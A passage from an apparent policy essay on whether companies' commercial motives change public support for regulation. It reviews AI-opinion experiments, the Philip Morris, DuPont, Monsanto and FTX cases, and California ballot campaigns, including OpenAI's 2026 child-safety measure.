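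Mitts and Raviv (2024) describe another American experiment in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*. They preregistered their plans before collecting data, then randomly varied the content and source of messages about racial bias in automated decisions, automation at work and the social effects of large language models, and measured support for regulation. The abstract listed by the Social Science Research Council gives the design but no results. They say they want to learn how elites influence the public and whether AI could become a partisan issue, so the experiment may be closer to Verasight's than to a test of commercial motive.

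### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics accuse AI companies of talking about human extinction to distract from the harm their products already do. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such warnings have that effect. They ran three preregistered experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and the rest Britons. Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across topics.

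Headlines about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses:

- In the first experiment, people who read about catastrophe thought AI slightly more capable of causing immediate harms.
- In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This is what the critics would predict, but it fell just short of statistical significance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.
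- In the third and largest, with 4,800 people, that drop did not reappear.

In the third experiment, all the groups also rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophic ones.

The results do not rule out bad motives, since a company could hope to distract people and fail. They also concern individual worries, and a person can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another. Time in a legislature is more limited, and a committee that spends its only hearing on extinction will not get to biased hiring software. Still, these experiments give little support to a voter who rejects safety rules on the grounds that the warnings behind them make the public forget present harms.

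### Executives, campaigners and funders

In focus groups run by Engagious, warnings from the AI executives Musk, Altman and Amodei failed to convince conservatives. But no group heard the same warning from a scientist, so the conservatives may have doubted the danger itself rather than the messengers. Both conservatives and liberals also disbelieved many of the claims in a rival script, which promised enormous gains in health, food production and the economy. Participants may have distrusted dramatic predictions about AI, whichever side made them.

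An advocate with a book to sell can still persuade a friendly audience. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent if AI companies went largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them.

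The audience had chosen to attend, and no comparison group heard the same case from someone without a book to promote. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the study. The study shows that a speaker with a conflict of interest can still persuade people, but not how much the conflict reduces the speaker's persuasiveness.

Pollsters have also tested the effect of campaign money. Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026), a repost of a Politico article, describes an April survey with hypothetical elections. Respondents were much less likely to choose a candidate whose backers wanted looser AI rules than one whose backers wanted stricter rules. But someone who wants strict rules would answer this way without any opinion about the backers' motives, because a candidate's backers suggest how the candidate will vote. To isolate the effect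 of those motives, a pollster would have to describe two groups that want the same rules, only one of which would profit from them.

Real voters may not recognize the backer. In the same survey, only 9% had heard of Leading the Future, an industry-aligned group that had raised more than $75 million for the 2026 elections. For most people, such a group's name will be a useful source cue only after someone explains who pays for it.

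### The missing experiment

Researchers have studied the audience's self-interest more directly than the advocate's. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, told Americans how technology would affect either routine jobs or white-collar ones. They expected people to favor regulation most when their own kind of work was at risk. The average response was modest, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly. An accusation of regulatory capture might also affect knowledgeable people more, because it too takes some knowledge to understand.

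To isolate commercial motive, a researcher could describe the same rule to everyone, such as compulsory independent audits, and vary only what people learn about its backer:

- no backer;
- a large AI company;
- the same company, with an explanation that it would gain because smaller rivals would struggle to afford the audits;
- the same company, with an explanation that the audits would reduce its profits;
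- independent scientists.

The company's expertise and fame would be the same in all three versions that mention it, so differences between those versions would come from what people thought it stood to gain or lose. The researcher should ask about trust in the company and support for the rule separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 69% to 64%, the size of the one in Verasight's survey, the experiment would need about 1,400 people per version, compared with about 850 in Verasight's.

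Until someone runs such an experiment, a reasonable guess is that a company's backing alone would lower support for a popular safety rule by a few points, and most supporters would stay. Lundgren and Tallberg's small gap is the best evidence for this, although it doesn't separate motive from competence. The guess is much less reliable once opponents explain how the company would profit, because participants in these experiments did not hear that argument about the rule they were judging. A small loss can also matter more for severe measures. A rule with 89% support would still be popular after losing ten points, but the AI pause in Politico's September poll had only 48% support.

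## Past controversies: companies that asked to be regulated

The experiments on AI rules left out the opponents in real campaigns who spend months explaining how a company would profit. Four earlier disputes involved plenty of suspicion about motives. Philip Morris asked Congress to regulate cigarettes, DuPont backed a treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals, Monsanto sought rules for genetically engineered crops, and the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX promoted a crypto bill. All of them stood to gain. The treaty worked, the crypto bill failed, and people still disagree about the rules for cigarettes and crops.

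### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over cigarettes. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency this authority. Soon after winning, Philip Morris began asking Congress to give the agency that power. *Understanding Philip Morris’s pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) traced this reversal through about 3,000 internal documents, which the company had to release under a legal settlement with 46 states.

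The company said it wanted "tough" but "reasonable" regulation. It accepted limits on advertising to children, but did not want the FDA to be able to eliminate nicotine or make cigarettes taste unappealing. It wanted health warnings to cover a quarter of the pack and have no pictures, and it wanted to keep describing some cigarettes as "light".

The company's public proposal left out one of its main demands, which concerned preemption (a higher level of government barring lower levels from making their own rules). A 1965 federal law stopped states from requiring their own warnings on cigarette packs, and courts had read it as also blocking some claims for damages. When a Republican senator's staff drafted a bill to repeal this protection, the company's chief lobbyist told them the company would do everything in its power to kill the bill.

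Philip Morris expected several benefits from regulation. In a poll it commissioned in 2001, 50% of adults had an unfavorable image of the company, but this fell to 35% when people knew it supported FDA regulation. A better reputation could help its share price, its political influence and its standing with jurors. Executives also thought some regulation was inevitable, and the Republican Congress of 2001 would write a milder law than a later Democratic one. And because Philip Morris already led the market, limits on advertising and new products would mostly hurt rivals trying to win its customers.

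Philip Morris also researched how people would interpret its motives. Participants in 12 focus groups found business reasons for supporting regulation more plausible than moral ones, so the company decided to talk about stability and predictability. The students Terwel studied likewise trusted energy companies more when the companies gave economic reasons. But a company that uses market research to choose which motives to admit is not necessarily being frank. The focus groups had also considered that Philip Morris might want milder regulation, and the company left that out of its core messages.

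Philip Morris hid some of its support as well. In June 2001 an executive told the Washington Post that the company did not back a House bill by Representative Tom Davis. Yet its public relations firm appears to have prepared talking points, an opinion article and a letter to colleagues for Davis to use. One of the company's lawyers also told a member of Congress that opposition from its competitors would stop people from seeing the effort as "pro-tobacco". Opposition from the rest of an industry is therefore weak evidence that a bill is tough on the company supporting it.

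The Davis bill failed. In 2004 Philip Morris endorsed a broader bill, which several large health charities also supported. A version of it became law in June 2009 after passing the Senate 79 to 17 and the House 307 to 97.

Competitors, politicians and health researchers were suspicious of Philip Morris's support for the law. AOL News reported in June 2009 that the company's main rivals said restrictions on new products would lock in its market share. Critics nicknamed the law the Marlboro Monopoly Act, after the company's best-known brand. Tobacco Analysis (2009), a blog, quotes Senator Bob Bennett, who opposed the law because it did too little about youth smoking and because he thought Philip Morris should have no part in writing it. President Obama presented the law as a victory over the tobacco lobby. The Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’*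 (2009) contrasted that claim with the company's years of support for the law.

The law gave Philip Morris some of what it had wanted. According to *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009), the FDA could reduce nicotine but not eliminate it, and could not ban cigarettes. Products already on sale in February 2007 did not need FDA approval. The law banned many flavorings but not menthol, and gave tobacco interests three non-voting seats on the FDA's advisory committee.

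But the law also required large picture warnings, let states and cities restrict tobacco advertising, and banned terms such as "light" unless the FDA approved them. Philip Morris had resisted all three in 2001. The American Cancer Society's campaigning arm welcomed the law in *President to Sign Historic Legislation* (2009).

Glantz and colleagues complained partly that health groups had missed an opportunity. The groups had negotiated the basic terms when they expected Republicans to stay in power, and did not ask for more after the 2008 election. This is a more limited charge than saying the law did harm, and it is harder to test, since nobody knows whether a stronger bill would have passed.

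The picture warnings show that public acceptance of a measure does not guarantee that it will take effect. *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* cites earlier studies in which about 70% of American adults supported such warnings. Cigarette companies sued, and an appeals court struck down the first set in 2012. The FDA issued new ones in 2020, but lawsuits were still delaying them at the end of 2022.

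Greater trust in Philip Morris would have been a bad result for health campaigners. Glantz and colleagues note that distrust of tobacco companies helps persuade people not to smoke. In the company's research, 63% of Americans agreed that FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe. Malone warned in UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005) that this was a reason to be cautious about any bill the company found acceptable.

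### DuPont and the ozone layer

CFCs are chemicals that manufacturers once used widely in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the world's largest producer, spent the next decade resisting regulation. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* collects the company's denials, including a 1975 remark attributed to its chairman that the theory was "a science fiction tale".

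In September 1986 DuPont came out in favor of international limits on CFCs. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), the company changed its position after British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. DuPont expected strict American rules to follow. Its own scientists then calculated that growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and they recommended holding production at its existing level.

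DuPont preferred a transition away from CFCs over 20 to 30 years, while the American Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted 10. DuPont also wanted the limits to apply abroad. When the United States restricted CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s, European producers kept selling them, and American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market.

DuPont had a good commercial reason to want CFCs gone. CFCs were cheap, and the company made little money on them. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and to have fewer producers, because they were hard to make. But customers would not buy the substitutes while they could still get CFCs.

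Suppose a company sells 100 tons of CFCs at $1,000 a ton, and each ton costs $950 to make. Its profit is $5,000. If a ban on CFCs lets it sell 40 tons of a substitute at $6,000 a ton, and each ton costs $5,000 to make, its profit rises to $40,000 even though it sells much less. These figures are invented, but DuPont hoped for the same kind of result.

European producers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough in substitutes and wanted a treaty that would help it exploit its lead. They reluctantly accepted limits, but only ones that allowed some growth. In its account, Greenpeace instead questions whether a company that had denied the danger for so long could be trusted to deal with it.

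In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by 2000, a larger cut than DuPont's scientists had recommended. Measurements from aircraft then linked chlorine to the ozone hole, and an international panel reported in March 1988 that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. In 1990 governments agreed to a complete phase-out, and the ozone layer has since begun to recover.

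A DuPont executive later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of that decision. This could be true but misleading, because management had already turned towards substitutes in 1986. The company could decide on scientific grounds in 1988 partly because it had dealt with the commercial problem two years earlier.

DuPont's support did not give it control over the rules. In 1990 Congress taxed some of the extra profit that producers would make from the CFC shortage. It also limited HCFCs, substitutes that do less damage to ozone, although DuPont had argued that they were necessary and planned to meet up to 40% of future demand with them. Electronics companies found ways to clean circuit boards without DuPont's products, or to avoid cleaning them, so DuPont lost some of its most profitable sales.

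Environmentalists and officials praised DuPont for the phase-out, and its relations with Congress improved, but Maxwell and Briscoe report no polls on whether the wider public trusted it more. They call DuPont's alliance with environmental groups "the green and the greedy". It sounds much like the alliance of bootleggers and Baptists, who both supported Sunday bans on alcohol, but Maxwell and Briscoe want regulators to look for more such alliances. Companies that would gain from a rule can break up their industry's opposition to it.

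### Monsanto and engineered crops

Monsanto asked for regulation before it had any genetically modified products to sell. *Biotechnology Food* (Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen, 2001) reports that four of its executives visited Vice President George Bush in late 1986 to ask for federal rules on genetically modified food. The request was unusual because the administration was removing regulations in other industries. Monsanto had already been lobbying for rules when President Reagan approved a framework for biotechnology that June, described in a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1986). The FDA, the EPA and the Department of Agriculture became responsible for overseeing the technology.

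The executives hoped that rules would reassure the public. They feared that without rules, nervous consumers might ruin an investment worth billions of dollars. An internal plan from October 1986 also proposed inviting consumer and environmental groups to be regular advisers.

Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who opposed biotechnology, dismissed the framework as industry guidelines "rubber stamped by the Reagan administration". The Christian Science Monitor's *Biotech companies \`flash a thumbs-up' on US guidelines* (1986) also quotes the head of the White House working group, who denied any direct industry input and said that many scientists thought the government was being overzealous. But Henry Miller, who handled biotechnology at the FDA and supported the technology, later told Eichenwald and colleagues that the agencies had done exactly what big agricultural companies asked.

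In the early 1990s Monsanto's new managers decided that science had answered the safety concerns, and the company began pressing for fewer rules. In May 1992 Vice President Dan Quayle announced that companies could sell engineered foods without having to get government approval, test them or label them. Several FDA scientists objected. One of them, Louis Pribyl, wrote that the data did not support the "industry's pet idea" that engineering a plant would have no worrying unintended effects.

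The public then lost confidence in Monsanto's products, especially in Europe. Exports of engineered foods to Europe stopped, and some American food companies promised to avoid certain engineered ingredients. Rifkin said that mandatory tests and labels would have made it harder to mobilize the opposition. Thomas Urban, a retired head of the seed company Pioneer, thought the industry should have insisted on labels.

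These recollections come from interested parties. Rifkin had reason to portray his campaign as a response to weak rules, though he had opposed biotechnology for more than a decade. Some of Monsanto's retired executives had designed the strategy that their successors abandoned. Distrust also had other causes. Before 1992 Monsanto had upset many consumers by developing a growth hormone for dairy cows, and European farmers were already wary of engineered food.

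Most scientists consider engineered foods safe to eat. If they are right, the 1992 policy may have harmed the companies more than it harmed consumers. Even when a product is safe, a rule can be too weak to win public trust, because people who cannot judge the product themselves need evidence that someone independent has checked it.

### Trust, labels and engineered food

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reviews several surveys in which people who trusted scientists and regulators were more accepting of engineered food. People who distrusted the food industry but trusted environmental watchdogs were more likely to oppose it. As with the polls on AI companies, a general unease about technology could explain part of the link between trust and acceptance.

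These surveys are about accepting a product, and distrust may have the opposite effect on accepting a rule. Zhang and Dafoe describe a 2010 study by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which people who distrusted others were more likely to want government regulation, even where they thought the government was corrupt. In a 2015 study with more data, Hans Pitlik and Ludek Kouba found that people preferred regulation if they trusted the government more than they trusted large companies. So a person who distrusts both government and companies may not see regulation as a solution.

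In Zhang and Dafoe's June 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, trust in the organizations developing and managing AI did not predict support for developing it, contrary to the usual pattern. Few people had experience with chatbots then. When Bullock and colleagues surveyed Americans five years later, they did find a link between distrust of AI companies and support for slowing AI.

A Vermont law let researchers see what happens when companies have to disclose something they would rather leave out. From July 1, 2016, the state required labels on food produced wholly or partly with genetic engineering. Many scientific organizations had opposed such labels, and some experts expected them to frighten people. Because the legislature passed the law, residents had not gone through an advertising campaign like the one before California's 2012 vote on labels. A federal law replaced Vermont's within weeks,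 but the labels stayed on many packages for months.

*Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) compared survey responses from Vermont with those from the rest of the country, 7,871 in all. The table gives average opposition or concern on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
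| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| November 2016 (after labels) | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 (after labels) | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

The study subtracted the change in opposition elsewhere from the change in Vermont, a method called difference-in-differences, in case opinion was shifting everywhere for other reasons. Average opposition in Vermont fell from 3.85 before the labels to 3.62 after them, while in the rest of the country it rose from 3.23 to 3.27. The estimated effect of the labels is therefore a drop of about 0.28 points.

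Kolodinsky and Lusk's headline figure, a 19% fall in opposition, comes from a model that allows Vermont and the rest of the country to have different trends. Opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels appeared, and the model assumes it would have kept rising without them. This roughly doubles the simpler model's estimate of the fall, to 0.59 points. They then divide the 0.59 points by the predicted level after labeling. Dividing by the level predicted without labels would give 16%, and the simpler model would give about 7%.

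The result also depends heavily on the survey date. By March 2017, Vermont's average and its gap with the rest of the country were both almost the same as in March 2014. The drop could be a real but temporary effect of the labels, or opposition could have been unusually high in March 2016 for some other reason. It is hard to tell which with only one state and five survey dates.

The two groups also answered different questions. Vermonters said by telephone how strongly they supported or opposed engineered ingredients, while people elsewhere said online how worried they were about a health hazard. This matters only if the difference between answers to the two questions changes over time, which could happen if news about labeling affects opposition and worry differently.

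The study is still useful evidence against the fear that labels would cause alarm. Lusk writes in *GMO labels* that he had expected labels to make people more concerned, so he had no obvious wish to find the opposite. Kolodinsky and Lusk could not tell why the drop occurred. Labels may have made people trust companies more, or given them a choice about what to buy. If choice was the reason, we should not expect the same effect from disclosures about AI models that people cannot avoid.

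### Sam Bankman-Fried and the 2022 crypto bill

FTX was an exchange where customers could buy, sell and store cryptocurrencies. In 2022 its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, campaigned for the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, a bill by Senators Debbie Stabenow, a Democrat, and John Boozman, a Republican. The bill would have required crypto trading platforms to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), prevent abusive trading and protect their customers' assets.

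Kristin Smith, who led a crypto trade association, told Fortune (2022) that Bankman-Fried and FTX were the driving force behind the bill. He had also met the CFTC's chair, Rostin Behnam, 10 times about a separate application. CoinDesk's *The 'SBF Bill'* (2022) reports that Bankman-Fried donated at least $26,600 to Stabenow and $8,700 to Boozman that year.

The bill would have given FTX official approval and, according to critics, an advantage over competitors. Some of those competitors offered decentralized finance (DeFi), in which software handles trades without a company in the middle. The Block's *DeFi advocates push back against FTX-backed crypto bill* describes their argument that the bill favored exchanges like FTX. Thomson Reuters reported that other critics thought the bill would give the CFTC broad new powers at the expense of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the other main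 regulator of American markets.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing its customers' money. His support, which had once helped the bill, became a burden. Kitco News' *Sens Stabenow and Boozman push for final crypto bill* (2022) suggested that his association with the bill might cripple its chances, even though FTX's failure strengthened the case for regulation. In The Block's *Senators moving forward with SBF-backed bill after FTX collapse*, Stabenow said the collapse showed an urgent need for federal oversight.

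CFTC chair Behnam told senators that the bill could have prevented FTX's collapse, according to Blockworks' *SBF-Backed Crypto Bill Could Have Prevented FTX Catastrophe, CFTC Chair Says*. He had a conflict of interest too, since the bill would have given his agency more power and money. But anyone could check part of his claim by reading the bill, which required exchanges to protect customers' assets, something FTX had failed to do.

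The theory of costly signals may explain why Bankman-Fried would support such a requirement while misusing his customers' money. He could enjoy a reputation for responsibility immediately, but the CFTC would not have inspected FTX under the new law until Congress had passed it and the agency had written detailed rules. The prospect of inspections that far off may not deter someone who badly needs to look trustworthy now.

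The bill never became law, but Bankman-Fried's disgrace may not have been the only reason, since DeFi advocates had opposed it before FTX collapsed. Its sponsors pledged to press on after the collapse, but The Block's *Bankman-Fried-backed bill to feature in Congress' first FTX hearing* (2022) reported that other senators were unsure about moving forward. The session of Congress ended a few weeks later. These reports cover lawmakers and the industry, and include no polls on whether voters had turned against the bill.

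### Why the results differed

All four cases involved self-interest, so its presence alone cannot show whether a rule served the public. It is more informative to look at what the company would have to give up. DuPont could accept the end of CFCs because it expected to profit from replacing them. Philip Morris made its money from cigarettes, so a rule that ended smoking would have destroyed its business.

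An AI company might profit from a rule that pushed customers towards safer models if it was the best at making them, as DuPont hoped to be at making substitutes. A strict limit on capabilities would instead restrict what the company could sell.

The cases also differed in who supplied the evidence, who wrote the rules and who enforced them.

| Case | Independent evidence | Who wrote the rules | Who enforced them |
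|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Decades of health research, and court findings that companies had deceived the public | Congress, in a compromise between health groups and Philip Morris | The FDA, with companies able to sue |
| CFCs | Measurements of the atmosphere by outside scientists | Governments, which later tightened them | National governments |
| Engineered crops | FDA scientists' requests for testing, which the government rejected | The government, largely as the industry wished | Companies themselves, for food safety tests after 1992 |
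| Crypto | Little outside knowledge of how FTX used customers' money | Senators, with Bankman-Fried's help | Nobody, because the bill failed |

Independent science was not enough, since the evidence against cigarettes was at least as strong as the evidence against CFCs. The two cases differed partly in how easily new evidence could lead to stricter rules. Governments that had agreed to halve CFC production agreed to end it once scientists found that the damage was worse than expected. The tobacco law requires the FDA to consider whether a new product standard is technically achievable and whether it might create a black market. Glantz and colleagues expected companies to use those requirements to fight regulations in court for years.

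Enforcement was also easier for CFCs because fewer than half a dozen major companies made most of them, and officials could measure how much each produced. The cost to each user was small as well, because CFCs made up only a small part of the price of a refrigerator. Few companies train frontier AI models, but officials cannot measure how dangerous a model is as easily as they can weigh a chemical.

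The four cases differ in too many ways for us to tell which differences mattered most. These disputes are also famous because something dramatic happened, and quieter ones might look different, as might nuclear power or the early oversight of recombinant DNA. The evidence is uneven too, because Philip Morris had to release its private discussions under its settlement with the states, whereas DuPont's officials spoke to Maxwell and Briscoe voluntarily. One success is enough to refute the claim that a rule must be bad if a company profits from it, but we cannot tell from four cases how often such rules turn out well.

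No one measured how much suspicion of the company changed public support for each rule. The votes in Congress suggest that a bill with a widely disliked backer can still pass if other people vouch for it. Philip Morris had a far worse reputation in 2009 than Bankman-Fried had before FTX collapsed, yet the tobacco law passed easily. Cancer, heart and lung charities that had fought Philip Morris for decades supported the law, whereas the crypto bill's best-known champion was Bankman-Fried. A senator could therefore vote for the tobacco law without relying on Philip Morris.

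## Votes in which industry took a side

In a ballot measure, citizens vote directly on a law, and many know little about it beyond the advertising, whereas a senator who doubts a company's word can consult charities and experts before voting on a bill. California holds many ballot measures, and industries with something to lose often spend heavily on them. Knowing that an industry supports one side can make voters less likely to choose it, but several industries have won anyway.

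### Five insurance measures on one ballot

Car insurance premiums in California rose by an average of 40% over three years in the 1980s. The Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader’s Prop. 103* describes a deadlocked legislature, many of whose members had taken money from both insurers and trial lawyers. Voters therefore faced five competing measures in November 1988. The various sides spent more than $81 million on them, with over three quarters coming from the insurers' side.

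The consumer advocate Ralph Nader backed Proposition 103, which ordered a 20% cut in insurance premiums. The insurance industry responded with Proposition 104, which would have canceled Proposition 103 if both passed and 104 got more votes. Consumer Watchdog's *Insurance Reform in California*, written by the campaigners behind Proposition 103, calls this a Trojan horse.

Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, used an exit poll to find out how people coped with such a complicated choice. Voters in Los Angeles County said how they had voted, which measures would do what, and where the insurance industry stood on each. Lupia then compared three groups:

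- voters who knew a good deal about the measures and also knew the industry's position;
- voters who knew little about the measures but did know the industry's position;
- voters who knew neither.

The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the share voting yes in each less informed group and the share among well-informed voters.

| Measure | Backer | Main aim | Gap for voters who knew only the industry's position | Gap for voters who knew neither |
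|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Trial lawyers | Milder rate cuts and good-driver discounts | 0.5 | 27.8 |
| 101 | One insurance company | Rate cuts and limits on claims | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| 103 | Consumer groups and Nader | Large rate cuts and state control of rates | 0.6 | 49.4 |
| 104 | Insurance industry | Payment by a driver's own insurer, whoever was at fault | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| 106 | Insurance industry | Limits on lawyers' fees | 2.0 | 34.8 |

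Poorly informed voters who knew where the insurers stood voted almost exactly like well-informed voters. On Proposition 103, the vote among those who knew neither the facts nor the insurers' position differed from that of well-informed voters by 49 points.

The match is probably less close than it looks. Lupia's scoring gave people credit for leaving wrong answers blank, so someone guessing at random had about an even chance of counting as well informed. Under a stricter scoring of the same data, the gaps for voters who knew only the industry's position grow to 3 to 8 points, still smaller than the 11 to 36 points for those who knew neither. Voters who noticed the insurers' position may also have differed from other voters in ways the poll didn't measure, such as how much they disliked insurers.

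### Why the insurers' position was informative

Insurers want high premiums and drivers want low ones, so drivers had reason to doubt a measure that insurers supported. Insurers also could not easily hide their preferences, because pretending to like Proposition 103 would have meant helping to pass it.

In *Models from The Democratic Dilemma*, Lupia (2004) describes a model he developed with Mathew McCubbins of when a voter should believe a speaker. The voter chooses between two options, and the speaker, who may be lying, says which is better. If nothing discourages lying, the speaker can persuade the voter only if the voter thinks it more likely than not that the two of them want the same thing, and sees some chance that the speaker knows which option is better. A penalty for lying, a chance that someone will check the claim, or a visible cost of speaking can make up for a lack of trust.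 For that reason, Lupia recommends making it easier for voters to "follow the money".

This was not always easy in 1988, because the industry gave some of its money through groups whose names suggested they spoke for consumers. Lupia (1991), in *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*, warns that rich interests can manipulate a result when voters have no credible cues.

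Only Proposition 103 passed, with 51% of the vote. Los Angeles Times (1988) reported a September survey that put support for it as high as 74%. By October it was 50%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll : Nader’s Proposal Is Sole Insurance Plan Favored*. Given that drop, the insurers' advertising probably reduced support, though not quite enough to defeat the measure. Consumer Watchdog says instead that the advertising backfired by drawing attention to how much the insurers were spending.

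Proposition 100 offers a rough test of how much the backer mattered. It promised some of the same things as Proposition 103, but the trial lawyers paid for it, and it lost by about three to two. The Los Angeles Times' *Head-On Voter Collision Totals Special Interests* argued that voters chose the measure they least associated with narrow interests. The ten-point difference between the two measures fits that explanation. But Proposition 100 also offered smaller rate cuts, and some voters may have preferred Proposition 103 for that reason alone.

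### A later test of the same idea

Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, looked for Lupia's effect in another vote. California's Proposition 7, in 2008, would have required utilities to get half their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. Opponents, funded mostly by the utilities, spent almost $30 million, and supporters spent almost $10 million. Student volunteers asked 1,002 people leaving polling places in San Diego whether they wanted more renewable power even at higher prices, how they had voted, and what they knew about the measure.

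As in 1988, voters who knew the utilities' position voted in line with their stated preference about as often as voters who knew the basic facts. But voters who knew neither did so just as often, and knowing that the utilities opposed the measure made no measurable difference. About 26% of the sample had voted against their stated preference.

Lupia assumed that well-informed voters had chosen correctly, whereas Burnett and colleagues compared each person's vote with that person's stated preference. The utilities' position was also harder to interpret than the insurers', because several environmental groups opposed Proposition 7 too, which they considered badly written. A supporter of renewable power who knew only that the utilities opposed the measure might have voted yes and regretted it.

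Burnett and colleagues also found signs of a "defensive no", in which people reject a complicated measure to be safe. Of the voters who favored more renewable power, 36% voted against the measure, while only 12.5% of those who did not favor more renewable power voted for it. This caution helps any industry fighting a new rule, whether or not people trust the industry.

### Food labels: an industry defeats a popular rule

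Proposition 37, on the ballot in 2012, would have required labels on most foods with genetically engineered ingredients. More than 60% of likely voters supported it in early polls, according to a news report reposted by GMWatch, a group critical of such foods. Opponents then spent $45.6 million to the supporters' $8.9 million. Food Safety News (2012) reports that Monsanto was the opponents' largest contributor, with $8.1 million, followed by DuPont.

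Although California required campaign advertisements to name their biggest funders, so voters could find out who was paying, the measure to label genetically engineered foods lost. The first counts showed a six-point defeat, but the official record, *Genetically Engineered Foods. Labeling* (2012), gives a final result of 48.6% to 51.4%.

Supporters blamed the difference in spending. Stacy Malkan, an organizer of the campaign for labels, told WGBH (2012) that "we couldn't get up on the air". Food Safety News also faulted supporters for writing the law poorly and failing to explain it. Some of the fall in support may have had little to do with either, since backing for ballot measures often shrinks as a vote approaches. Bowler and Donovan (1994) studied early supporters of ballot measures who moved to "no" during the campaign.

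The campaigns over Proposition 103 and Proposition 37 went much the same way, although people sometimes cite the first as proof that voters see through industry money and the second as proof that they do not. Each began with a popular measure and a distrusted industry, support fell by more than ten points, and the final results were less than three points apart. The industry's bad reputation may have been worth a few points in both votes, enough to save Proposition 103, which started at 74%, but not Proposition 37, which started in the 60s.

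### Gig work: an industry passes its own rule

Proposition 22, in 2020, was a harder test for the companies behind it because they were proposing a law rather than opposing one. California had passed a law requiring companies such as Uber, Lyft and DoorDash to treat their drivers as employees. The measure let the companies keep their drivers as independent contractors and added a few benefits.

Six weeks before the election, 39% of likely voters supported California's Proposition 22 and 25% were undecided, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Uber and Lyft persuaded California to vote their way* (2020). It won with 58.63% of the vote, the certified figure in Ballotpedia's *California App Based Drivers Regulations Initiative (2020)*. If nobody who had already decided changed their mind, almost four fifths of the undecided must have voted yes.

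The companies and their allies spent $204 million, while the labor unions leading the opposition raised about $16 million. The companies openly backed the measure, sending messages about it through their own apps. They also signed up more than 120,000 drivers as supporters and put many of them in advertisements. Drivers had a financial interest too, but it was more sympathetic than Uber's.

Someone who thought the companies were greedy could still have voted for the measure, believing it would restrain them. In preliminary results from a survey of 23,500 people who voted by mail, 40% of those who had voted yes said they were ensuring a livable wage for drivers. Paul Mitchell, who conducted the survey, said the companies had taken over their opponents' best message. The companies advertised new benefits, although state law already promised employees better ones.

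Mark DiCamillo, the pollster who had found the 39%, thought it mattered that a yes vote would leave drivers' work as it was. Uber and Lyft had also threatened to leave California, raise prices or cut jobs if they lost, so voters who would normally choose no out of caution had reason to choose yes.

San Francisco, where Uber and Lyft have their headquarters, voted 60% against. The political scientist Jason McDaniel said voters there had treated the measure as a referendum on the companies, which many blamed for the city's problems. Suspicion may therefore have mattered most where people knew the companies best. But San Francisco is more left-wing than most of California, and drivers' groups campaigned hard there, so the result may have other causes.

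If the same pattern holds for AI, opponents of a strict safety rule will have an advantage in any public vote because they can defend the status quo. A company that writes a mild rule close to its existing practice will also have an advantage.

### OpenAI's measure for child safety

OpenAI tried to put its own measure before California's voters in 2026, when Common Sense Media, a charity that campaigns for children's safety online, was already planning one on chatbots. According to CalMatters (2026), OpenAI's measure largely repeated existing law, while the charity's included new bans on children using certain AI systems. Both had a clause under which the measure with more votes would prevail, a device the insurers had tried to use in 1988.

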